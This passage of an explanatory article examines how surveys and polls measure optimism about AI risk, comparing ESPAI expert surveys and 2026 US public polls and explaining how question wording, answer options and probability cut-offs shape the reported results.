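# Measuring whether people are optimistic about AI risk

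## What does it mean to be optimistic about AI risk, and who has been asked?

Opinion research on AI risk covers how likely people think it is that artificial intelligence will do grave harm, how they feel about that prospect, and what they want done about it. The harms range from false information and lost jobs to catastrophe, meaning a very large loss of life, and human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. Pollsters now question the general public as well, and did so in the United States at least three times in September and October 2026. News reports often describe a group simply as optimistic or pessimistic, but "optimistic" has several meanings, and one person can be an optimist under some of them and a pessimist under others.

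### Five meanings of "optimistic"

A person called optimistic about AI risk may have a hopeful temperament, feel excited rather than worried, expect AI to do more good than harm, put a low probability on disaster, or trust people to manage the risk.

Psychologists mostly use "optimism" to mean a personality trait. Michael Scheier and Charles Carver (1985), in *Optimism, Coping, and Health*, treated it as a general expectation that good things rather than bad ones will happen, and built a questionnaire, the Life Orientation Test, to measure it. Respondents rate their agreement with statements about life in general, such as that they usually expect the best in uncertain times. None of the statements is about technology. People with this trait may well give more optimistic answers about AI too, but researchers who measure only views on AI cannot tell how much of that optimism comes from the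 trait.

Calling people unrealistically optimistic means that their hopeful expectations are mistaken, so the phrase does not add a sixth meaning of optimism to the five. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) studied one such mistake by asking 258 college students to compare their own chances of 42 good and bad events with their classmates' chances. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. They could not all be right, because the members of a group cannot on average have better chances than the group's average. People may make the same mistake about some effects of AI, for example by thinking that it will take other people's jobs but not their own. They cannot make it about extinction, which would kill everyone alive, so each person faces the same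 risk as their neighbours. A low estimate of extinction risk may still be wrong, but not because people misjudge how their own risk compares with other people's.

"Optimistic" can also describe a present feeling, such as excitement as opposed to worry. A feeling doesn't indicate when an outcome will happen or how likely it is, and people may worry a good deal about a terrible outcome even if they think it unlikely. Journalists sometimes confuse feelings with beliefs about what could happen. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but some of those people may not be frightened at all.

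Optimism can also mean believing that the good from AI will outweigh the bad. Someone can believe this and still see a substantial chance of disaster, as long as they think a good outcome is more likely, and many AI researchers hold both views. Other people use "optimist" for someone who puts a low probability on disaster, but what counts as low depends on the comparison. An eight per cent chance is much lower than the chance of a coin landing heads, but far higher than the risk passengers accept when they board an aircraft.

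The last kind of optimism is confidence that people will manage the risk. It concerns the conduct of companies, governments and researchers more than the technology itself. An engineer may consider advanced AI extremely dangerous and still trust its makers to take the necessary precautions in time. Another may think the danger is modest but expect nobody to do anything about it.

A measure of optimism has to specify what people are optimistic about, as well as what "optimistic" means. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* contrasts "expert optimism" with "public anxiety". The first is an expectation and the second is a feeling, and the reader cannot tell from the phrase whether the two groups answered the same question.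 Forecasters sometimes call people optimistic if they expect AI to become powerful soon. That is a view about the speed of progress, not about risk, and some of the people most afraid of the result hold it.

### One person, several verdicts

Ruth, an invented person, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 8% and the chance of a very good outcome at 70%. She is worried and favours regulation.

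One way to record Ruth's views is to ask her a question from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among published AI researchers. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a betting market on a coming ESPAI result, reproduces the wording. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (e.g. human extinction). Ruth might enter 70, 12, 6, 4 and 8, if extinction is the only extremely bad outcome she has in mind. Good outcomes then total 82% and bad ones 12%.

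| Question put to Ruth | Her answer | How the result reads |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI make you more excited or more worried? | Worried | Pessimist |
| Are good outcomes more likely than bad ones? | Yes, 82% against 12% | Optimist |
| Do you put extinction at 5% or more? | Yes | Pessimist |
| Do you put extinction at 10% or more? | No | Optimist |
| Should the government regulate AI? | Yes | Pessimist, on the usual reading |

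The two rows on extinction differ only in the threshold the analyst chooses. Grace and colleagues use both thresholds in their abstract, 5% for one finding and 10% for another, so Ruth would count as concerned in one sentence but not in the next.

Her support for regulation is harder to read than the table suggests. Suppose she thinks extinction has a 2% chance if governments adopt strict rules and a 20% chance if they do not, and that the odds of their adopting such rules are two in three. Her overall figure is then

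(2/3 × 2%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 8%.

Given these numbers, Ruth wants regulation because she thinks it works, and she expects it to happen. If a pollster asked her whether people will manage the risk, she would say "probably", and the pollster would count her as an optimist. Someone else could give the same 8% chance of extinction while believing that regulation makes no difference, so the extinction question would not show how much the two differ on whether anyone can control the risk. Asking how important regulation is would not separate them either, since a person can think a task is important without expecting anyone to do it.

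We can't infer Ruth's temperament, or how she would score on the Life Orientation Test, from her views on AI, because a cheerful person can worry about one particular technology.

Real people share her mixture of views. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI wrote that the technology could help bring about a far better future. They also saw a real risk of its abilities growing faster than people can understand or control, and they asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. A pollster could count the same 1,386 people as optimists or as pessimists.

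### The vocabulary of survey research

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording when its substance stays the same. In the textbook example, a surgeon tells some patients that 90 in 100 people survive an operation and others that 10 in 100 die, and the two groups may choose differently.

Researchers test for framing effects with split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a gap too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions. AI Impacts includes such experiments in ESPAI. When it asks about the timing of future milestones, for example, half the respondents get several years and give the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by each, while the other half get several probabilities and give the years.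 Comparing two separate polls provides much weaker evidence, because the respondents and dates differ as well as the wording.

The elicitation format is the form in which respondents must give their answer. According to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), most ESPAI questions require a choice along a scale, a probability, or a future year. Other surveys use yes or no, odds such as "1 in 1,000", or a blank box for free text. Ruth can report exactly 8% only if the format accepts a number.

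A survey's sampling frame is the list or population from which researchers draw the people they invite. For ESPAI in 2023, it was people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. Its results therefore describe published researchers, not the public or engineers at AI companies who publish nothing.

Some of the researchers invited to a survey will not reply. This causes nonresponse bias if their views differ from those of the people who do, and the bias can be large even in a big survey. Suppose 20,000 researchers are invited, half of them worried about AI and half not. If 20% of the worried and 10% of the unworried reply, the survey has 3,000 respondents, a response rate of 15%, and finds that two thirds of researchers are worried. These figures are invented, but the totals are close to those of ESPAI in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods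 explains why its staff think a large distortion is unlikely in their own case. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nonetheless lists selection and framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys in general.

The median and the mean each summarize many answers as one number. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people put the chance of disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%. If the highest answer drops from 82% to 32%, the mean falls to 10% and the median stays at 5%. A few extreme answers can therefore shift the mean, while the median doesn't show how extreme they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that attributed a single percentage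 for the end of humanity to AI researchers as a group. That percentage was the median of widely varying answers.

### The main surveys

ESPAI has had four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. The first two surveyed researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2022 round drew 738 replies that summer. For the 2023 round, which ran from 5 to 24 October, AI Impacts expanded to six venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 replies.

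The 2024 results do not appear to be out. Grace described them as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025, and on 25 March 2026 the creator of the Manifold market was extending its deadline to wait for them. The 2023 round is therefore the most recent ESPAI with published results, but it is no longer the largest or the latest survey of AI researchers.

A team at University College London has since asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, and RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises it. The question presupposes that the respondent has a worry, so the answers are better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how many do. On 7 November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving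 systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a further survey of AI researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The participants were experts on the risks in question and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They also tried to persuade one another. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), which lists the project under an earlier title, questions the choice of experts because the organisers invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an expert on AI, though he was not one.

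The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and asks a standing panel new questions in repeated waves. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists and superforecasters, along with a separate group from the general public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, on 10 November 2025. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

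Polls of the American public are shorter and more focused on current events. CBS News and Politico each ran one in September 2026 that included questions on whether AI might harm or destroy humanity. In October, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, asked US adults about the pace of AI development, what the government's priorities should be, and how well President Trump and the two main parties handle AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

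## How much do poll answers depend on the wording and the options offered?

In a national survey in June 2026, 9% of American adults gave the favourable answer about AI. In another survey less than four months later, 42% did. Both surveys had good samples, and public opinion rarely shifts by 33 points that quickly, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions and answer options.

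### Five surveys side by side

Roser (2026) compared these two surveys with three others in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research site Our World in Data. Roser used only probability samples, in which pollsters pick people at random, and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join.

The pollsters asked quite different questions. In June, Pew Research Center asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel, and respondents could say they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what AI's impact on the United States would be over the next ten years, on a five-step scale with "equal" in the middle (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Quinnipiac University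 asked people by telephone whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in their day-to-day lives, and offered no middle answer (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, the polling firm Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, on a scale running to "extremely" at both ends (reported in ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

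| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither | Unfavourable share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 9% | 52% | 38% | 85% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 18% | 39% | 43% | 68% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 34% | 55% | 11% | 62% |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 42% | 57% | 1% | 58% |

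The "neither" category combines middle answers, "not sure" and no answer. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer and 1% gave no answer. Gallup ran the fifth survey with Bentley University among 3,270 adults from 4 to 11 May, and its favourable share was also 9%.

Roser concludes that wording affects the answers but not their overall direction, since more Americans are negative than positive in all five surveys. This agreement is stronger evidence than any single poll, because a flaw in one question is unlikely to recur in four others with different wording, options and methods.

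"No matter how you ask" is too strong as a title. The conclusion holds for broad questions about AI's effects, but the same pollsters got different answers to some narrower ones. Ipsos found that 50% of Americans thought AI was good for them personally and 49% thought it was bad. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 43% said AI would do more good than harm in health care, and 45% said it would do more harm than good. In an earlier Annenberg wave, from 17 February to 20 March, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% expected a negative one.

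### Middle answers and "don't know"

The table cannot isolate the effect of a middle option because the surveys differ in other ways. For example, Quinnipiac used live telephone interviews, while Pew worked mostly online. Better evidence comes from split-ballot experiments that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran in the 1970s and described in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they offered a middle answer, the share of people giving that answer typically grew by 10 to 20 percentage points, while the balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same.

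If the same holds for AI, a middle option explains why Pew's favourable share is so small, but not why the respondents who took a side were so heavily unfavourable. Among people who took a side, 85% were unfavourable in Pew's survey and 58% in Ipsos's. Part of the remaining gap may come from the word "excited". Someone can find AI useful and expect it to do some good without feeling excited about it, and Pew offered no milder positive answer.

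An NBC News survey of registered voters fits the experiments better. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, reported in March that 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. When asked about their feelings about AI, 46% were negative and 26% positive, leaving 28% who were neither. The favourable and unfavourable shares were both smaller on the feelings question, but among people who took a side, the unfavourable share was almost the same, at 63% on risks and benefits and 64% on feelings.

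CNN's September poll apparently made people choose between concern and excitement, with no middle option, when it asked about AI one day surpassing human intelligence. Concern was the answer for 88% and excitement for the other 12%, according to a Korean news report, 김 (2026), *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*, which says the poll surveyed 1,206 adults on 16–17 September. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports that three-quarters of Americans in the poll felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth.

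Pew's 52% would rise to CNN's 75% if about 23 of the 37 points in Pew's middle group moved to the worried side. That is roughly six in ten of the group, a smaller worried majority than among the people who took a side in Pew's survey. This is only a rough guide, because CNN polled three months later, after a burst of alarming news, and asked about AI's rapid growth rather than its use in daily life.

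People who choose a middle answer, such as "equally concerned and excited", may also feel both strongly or feel neither. Quinnipiac avoided this problem in March by asking about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of Americans were very or somewhat excited and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. A pollster could accurately report from Quinnipiac's excitement question alone that about a third of Americans were excited about AI, and from Pew's question that fewer than one in ten were more excited than concerned.

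Offering a "don't know" option can also affect poll answers. Pew and Quinnipiac both asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, but only Pew offered "not sure" as an answer.

| Expected effect on jobs | Pew Research Center, June | Quinnipiac University, March |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 71% | 70% |
| More | 5% | 7% |
| Not much difference | 10% | 18% |
| Not sure or no answer | 15% | 5% |

The Pew and Quinnipiac polls had the same main result, even though Pew specified the next 20 years and Quinnipiac gave no date. Quinnipiac offered no option for undecided people, who seem to have chosen "not much difference" instead. Some people will even give opinions on things they cannot know about. George Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked residents of Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third took a position, but far fewer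 did so when the interviewer first offered them a chance to say they had no opinion.

The options offered matter less when most people lean heavily one way. Quinnipiac asked in March whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% thought it was not. CNN's figure in September was 71%. Annenberg offered a middle answer, "about the right amount", which 22% chose, but 68% still thought the government had done too little.

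### Society, the country or yourself

Other surveys have found results similar to the Ipsos finding that people think AI is bad for society but not for "me". In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact on society and on themselves. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 40% expected a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one, a gap of 24 points. For their own lives, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one, a gap of 8 points. The same people answered both questions, so differences in sampling or date cannot explain why the gaps differ.

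Answers about risk depend on whom the question asks about. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked how risky generative AI, which produces text and images, was for society, for the average American and for the respondent. The shares answering "very" or "extremely" were 40%, 32% and 23%. The drop from the average American to oneself could reflect a bias that Weinstein found in students, who thought bad events were more likely to happen to their classmates than to themselves. That bias could not account for the drop from society to the average American. When rating the risk to society, people may be thinking of harms to elections or public debate, which do not fall on anyone in particular. Views of the benefits hardly varied, with 22% rating generative AI very or extremely beneficial for society, 19% for the average American and 21% for themselves.

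Questions about people's own lives don't necessarily get more optimistic answers. When Quinnipiac asked about "your day-to-day life", 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with the 31% in Pew's survey who expected a negative impact on their own lives. Quinnipiac offered only two answers, while almost half of Pew's respondents chose neither positive nor negative.

When a pollster asks about AI in general, respondents must decide which of its uses to think about. Annenberg asked about thirteen areas across its two 2026 waves. The share expecting a positive impact was 41 points higher than the share expecting a negative one for medical research, but 63 points lower for personal privacy and data security. Two people with identical views on all thirteen areas could still give different answers about AI as a whole if one had just read about a new drug and the other about stolen data.

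### Order, agreement and loaded words

The order of questions can influence what people have in mind when they answer. In a 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in reporters from communist countries. When this question came first, 36% said yes, compared with 73% when it followed a question on whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, presumably because people felt bound to treat both sides alike. A question on human extinction could plausibly make answers to a later question on AI's everyday effects more pessimistic, though it might also make everyday harms seem minor. Fox News warns in the methodology note for its April 2026 poll that wording and order can influence results.

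People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Schuman and Presser gave one random group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. Another group got the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame, and 57% agreed. This tendency can bias any poll that asks people to endorse a single sentence, such as the well-known statement on extinction risk. Quinnipiac's good-or-harm question is largely free of this problem because it names both sides.

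Wording can change poll answers even when two questions are logically equivalent. In *Experiments in Wording Questions: II*, Donald Rugg (1941) described a test on two comparable national samples. In one, 46% thought the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy. In the other, 62% thought it should not allow them. The 16-point gap probably arose because "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". Schuman and Presser repeated the test in the 1970s with random assignment and found a gap in the same direction.

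Pollsters asking about AI policy also have to choose between wordings such as "forbid" and "not allow". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* mentions a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On Rugg's evidence, pollsters would probably find less support for a ban if they asked whether the government should "forbid" superintelligence than if they asked whether it should "not allow" superintelligence.

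A headline could easily confuse the results of three recent questions about the pace of AI, because each measured something different. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. In March, Quinnipiac had asked whether AI was moving faster than people expected, and 51% said it was. An enthusiast may be delighted that progress has beaten expectations, so this question measures surprise rather than approval. In September, Quinnipiac offered four courses of action for AI companies. Of those polled, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. The combined 77% is larger than the 64% who thought the pace too fast in October. The option to stop mentioned safety evaluation, which may have attracted some people who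 would not have backed a plain halt. CBS News summed up its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

Answers also depend on whether people tick items on a list or answer a question about each one. From 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to tick every word on a list that described their feelings about advances in AI. 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". A week earlier, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents had said they were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov recruits through an opt-in panel, so the samples differ, but the format alone could produce a large gap. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Jolene Smyth and colleagues, 2006) reports randomised experiments in which people endorsed more items when they had to answer yes or no to each one than when they ticked whatever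 applied. Someone who is mildly worried may tick only "cautious" on a list, but choose "somewhat concerned" when asked about concern alone.

### "Concerned" is not a probability

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, includes the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned, and 11% not concerned at all. Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) reports that the sample was 1,202 people and that 2% had no opinion.

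Quinnipiac's headline figure of 73% includes both people who were very concerned and people who were somewhat concerned. Roser cites the same figure but changes the claim from concern to belief, writing that 73% of Americans "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

People who are equally concerned can assign very different probabilities to extinction. Ruth puts the chance at 8% and is worried. Someone else might put it at 0.5% and be just as worried, because the loss would be total. A third person might put it at 30% but feel little concern because they think nothing can be done. The phrase "could potentially threaten" makes the answers even harder to convert into probabilities, since a threat can be real and never come true. For example, someone who expects dangerous AI but is confident that engineers will contain it could honestly answer "very concerned".

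Roser's wording is accurate if "a risk" means any chance above zero, because it makes little sense to be concerned about something you believe is impossible. In that case, 73% may be too low, since some of the 14% who are "not so concerned" probably think the danger is small but real. But in everyday speech, when people say they "believe there is a risk", they usually mean one worth taking seriously, and we can't tell from the poll how many Americans believe that.

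Other polls asked about the risk more directly, and the results depended on how strong a claim people had to accept. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in mid-September that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, which supports Roser's reading. In the October Ipsos survey, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Ruth would count among the concerned in Quinnipiac's poll but not among Jain's 27%, since few people would call an 8% chance "likely".

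The gap between 73% and 27% is much too large to ignore, but it doesn't cleanly measure the difference between concern and belief because these polls differ in date and sample. A pollster could measure that difference properly by asking a random half of a sample how concerned they are about extinction and the other half how likely they think it is.

Jain's title makes the opposite mistake to reading concern as belief. It says that voters who think extinction likely "don't care", which is a stretch. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% of the whole sample thought extinction likely without naming AI. But a voter who cannot pay the rent may choose prices and wages as their two issues and still be very concerned about AI.

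### Whether opinion is changing

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in early September 2026. Axios reported on 9 September that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had drawn more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

Two polls later that month seem to conflict on how far the public had reacted. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September. But answers to Quinnipiac's good-or-harm question had barely changed since March. The share expecting more harm in their day-to-day lives went from 55% to 53%, and the share expecting more good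 stayed at 34%. The March poll alone had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the two-point change could easily be chance.

Both pollsters could be right. News about extinction gives people a reason to rate AI's risks as more serious, but not necessarily to expect more trouble from the AI they use at work or at home. Quinnipiac's question about human survival was more likely to detect a reaction, but the results Quinnipiac published in March include no such question. There is therefore no way to tell from the 73% whether concern about human survival changed.

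Answers to the good-or-harm question can shift within a year. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell by only four points, so much of the increase may have come from people forming an opinion rather than changing one. Answers to other questions in the two polls changed by different amounts. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, but there was almost no change, from 75% to 76%, in the share who trusted AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever.

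Pew's surveys show the same contrast. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%, while the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%. A journalist could cite these two surveys to report either that American opinion on AI had barely changed or that it had become more pessimistic.

Answers to Pew's main question did change a lot over a longer period. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned. Pew's question that year opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so Roser's comparison of 2021 with 2026 uses slightly different questions. The change in wording probably had little effect, since the concerned share was 38% in December 2022, when Pew used the new wording. That share rose to 52% by August 2023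 with no further change to the question, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

Annenberg's spring and summer surveys provide the best evidence that a trend can depend on the question, because 1,241 people took part in both. Across the full samples, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* describes protests in dozens of states, and New York and Texas pausing permits for large centres. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points, a change small enough to be chance.

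Individual answers can change even when the overall results stay about the same. Annenberg interviewed some people in both spring and summer, and many gave a different answer about AI's impact the second time. Some of the new answers were more hopeful and others less, so the changes largely cancelled out. The correlation between the spring and summer answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else.

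## What is lost when a probability becomes a yes or no?

Most pollsters give people a few answers to choose from. In the ESPAI question that Ruth answered, AI Impacts asks for five percentages, ranging from the chance of extremely good outcomes (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to the chance of extremely bad ones (such as human extinction). Journalists rarely have room for five numbers per person, so readers usually see only the share of people who are optimists, or the share whose answer was above some percentage.

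### Five outcomes on one line

In the 2023 round, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call these people net optimists. Yet 48.4% of the net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 58.6% of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI has advanced a lot since October 2023, so these figures may be a poor guide to what researchers think today.

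Of the 68.3% of respondents who were net optimists, 48.4% saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is about a third of all respondents. In the whole sample, 58% gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, so more than half of that group were net optimists. If one article reported that 68% of researchers were optimistic and another that 58% saw a serious chance of disaster, readers might mistake these overlapping groups for opposing camps.

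It is also hard to rank people by optimism. For example, it is unclear whether Ruth is more optimistic than Daniel, another invented respondent, who expects AI to be useful and undramatic.

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 12% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Daniel | 5% | 75% | 15% | 5% | 0% |

If an analyst subtracts each person's bad total from their good total, Daniel is slightly more optimistic, by 75 points to 70. If the analyst instead scores the outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad and takes the weighted average, Ruth is much more optimistic, by 1.32 to 0.80. But an analyst who thinks extinction is far worse than flourishing is good might score extinction at −20 instead of −2. Ruth's average would then fall to −0.12, making her a pessimist even though her probabilities are the same.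 The ranking depends on how bad extinction is compared with how good the best outcome is, and neither Ruth nor Daniel has given a view on that.

Grace and colleagues used a weighted sum of this kind to rank 800 respondents in a chart, but they drew each person's full answer as a striped bar, so readers can see what the ranking leaves out. Many people in the chart gave large probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and 64% of the full sample gave some probability to both.

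A single scale can also blur a change over time. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. Researchers had become less hopeful about the best case, but the medians showed no increase in fear of the worst.

In 2023, a polling firm called the Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how optimistic they were about where "we will land with AI in the end". According to Grace and colleagues, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, which is close to ESPAI's 68.3%. Many of the professors may also have seen a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe, but they could not report that on a single scale of optimism.

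### What a cut-off does

Analysts often report the share of people whose answer is at or above some percentage. Suppose two groups of 100 people each give the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Everyone in group A says 9%. In group B, 60 people say 0% and 40 say 10%.

| Summary | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share at 10% or more | 0% | 40% |
| Share at 5% or more | 100% | 40% |
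| Mean | 9% | 4% |
| Median | 9% | 0% |

Group B looks more worried with a 10% cut-off, and group A looks more worried in all the other rows. With that cut-off, someone who says 9% is counted the same as someone who says 0%, but differently from someone who says 10%.

The ESPAI results show something similar. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers giving at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years. A journalist could have used the mean to report that researchers' fears had dropped by a third, or the median to report that they had not changed. The lower half of the answers, all between 0% and 5%, can add at most 2.5 points to the mean, so at least half of the five-point fall must have come from lower answers in the upper half. The 2023 survey included researchers from more venues, but this probably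 doesn't explain the fall, since respondents from the original two venues had much the same opinions as the rest.

Cut-offs at round numbers cause a further problem because people tend to answer in round numbers. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022), in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, had 250 people colour in squares on a grid of 100 to show what various phrases meant to them. About half of the answers ended in 0 or 5, when only about a fifth would if people had no preference. When many people say exactly 10%, "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" can give very different results. In group B, 40% of people say at least 10% and nobody says more than 10%. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results from their separate extinction questions, where the shares ranged from 41% to 51%. They probably meant "at least", since their abstract uses that wording.

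### The cut-off in the respondent's head

When a pollster asks for a yes or no, the respondent decides how likely something must be to count as a yes. The economist Thomas Juster (1966), in *The Logic of a Probability Survey*, used his own summer holiday as an example. He had made no plans for a family trip but thought he would very probably take one. He would have said yes if asked whether he "expected" to go, "don't know" if asked whether he "intended" to, and no if asked whether he "planned" to. Asked for the chances, he would have said about nine in ten, whichever verb the interviewer used.

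Juster was trying to forecast purchases of things like cars. He argued that people say they intend to buy when their probability of buying is above some threshold, which may differ from person to person. The share who say yes need not rise and fall with the average probability, and it gives no information about differences among those who say no. That was a serious gap because the people who said no made most of the purchases.

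Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out how much a yes or no can reveal at best. Suppose everyone says yes if they think an event at least 50% likely, and no otherwise. The people who say yes then have an average probability somewhere between 50% and 100%, and those who say no have one between 0% and 50%. If a share *q* says yes, the average for the whole group lies between

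*q* × 50% and (*q* × 100%) + ((1 − *q*) × 50%).

If people say yes whenever they put the chance at 50% or more, the share who say yes only narrows their average probability to a 50-point range. If everyone's estimate rose from 49% to 51%, the share saying yes would rise from 0% to 100%. In the poll that Jain described, 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction. If voters took "likely" to mean at least 50%, their average probability could be anything from 13.5% to 63.5%.

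Even this may assume too much. Manski checked the limits against a survey of American school leavers, who said in 1973 what they expected to be doing a year later. Unlike predictions about extinction, their answers could be compared with what happened. Only about 15% of those who expected to take vocational courses did so. Either they had misjudged their own futures or they had said yes to something they thought fairly unlikely.

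A yes-or-no question works worst when most people's probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. Few AI researchers in 2023 thought extinction was more likely than not. Most of their disagreement was between people who would have said no to that question, such as one who put the probability at 0.1% and another who put it at 30%.

### How a probability turns into a headcount

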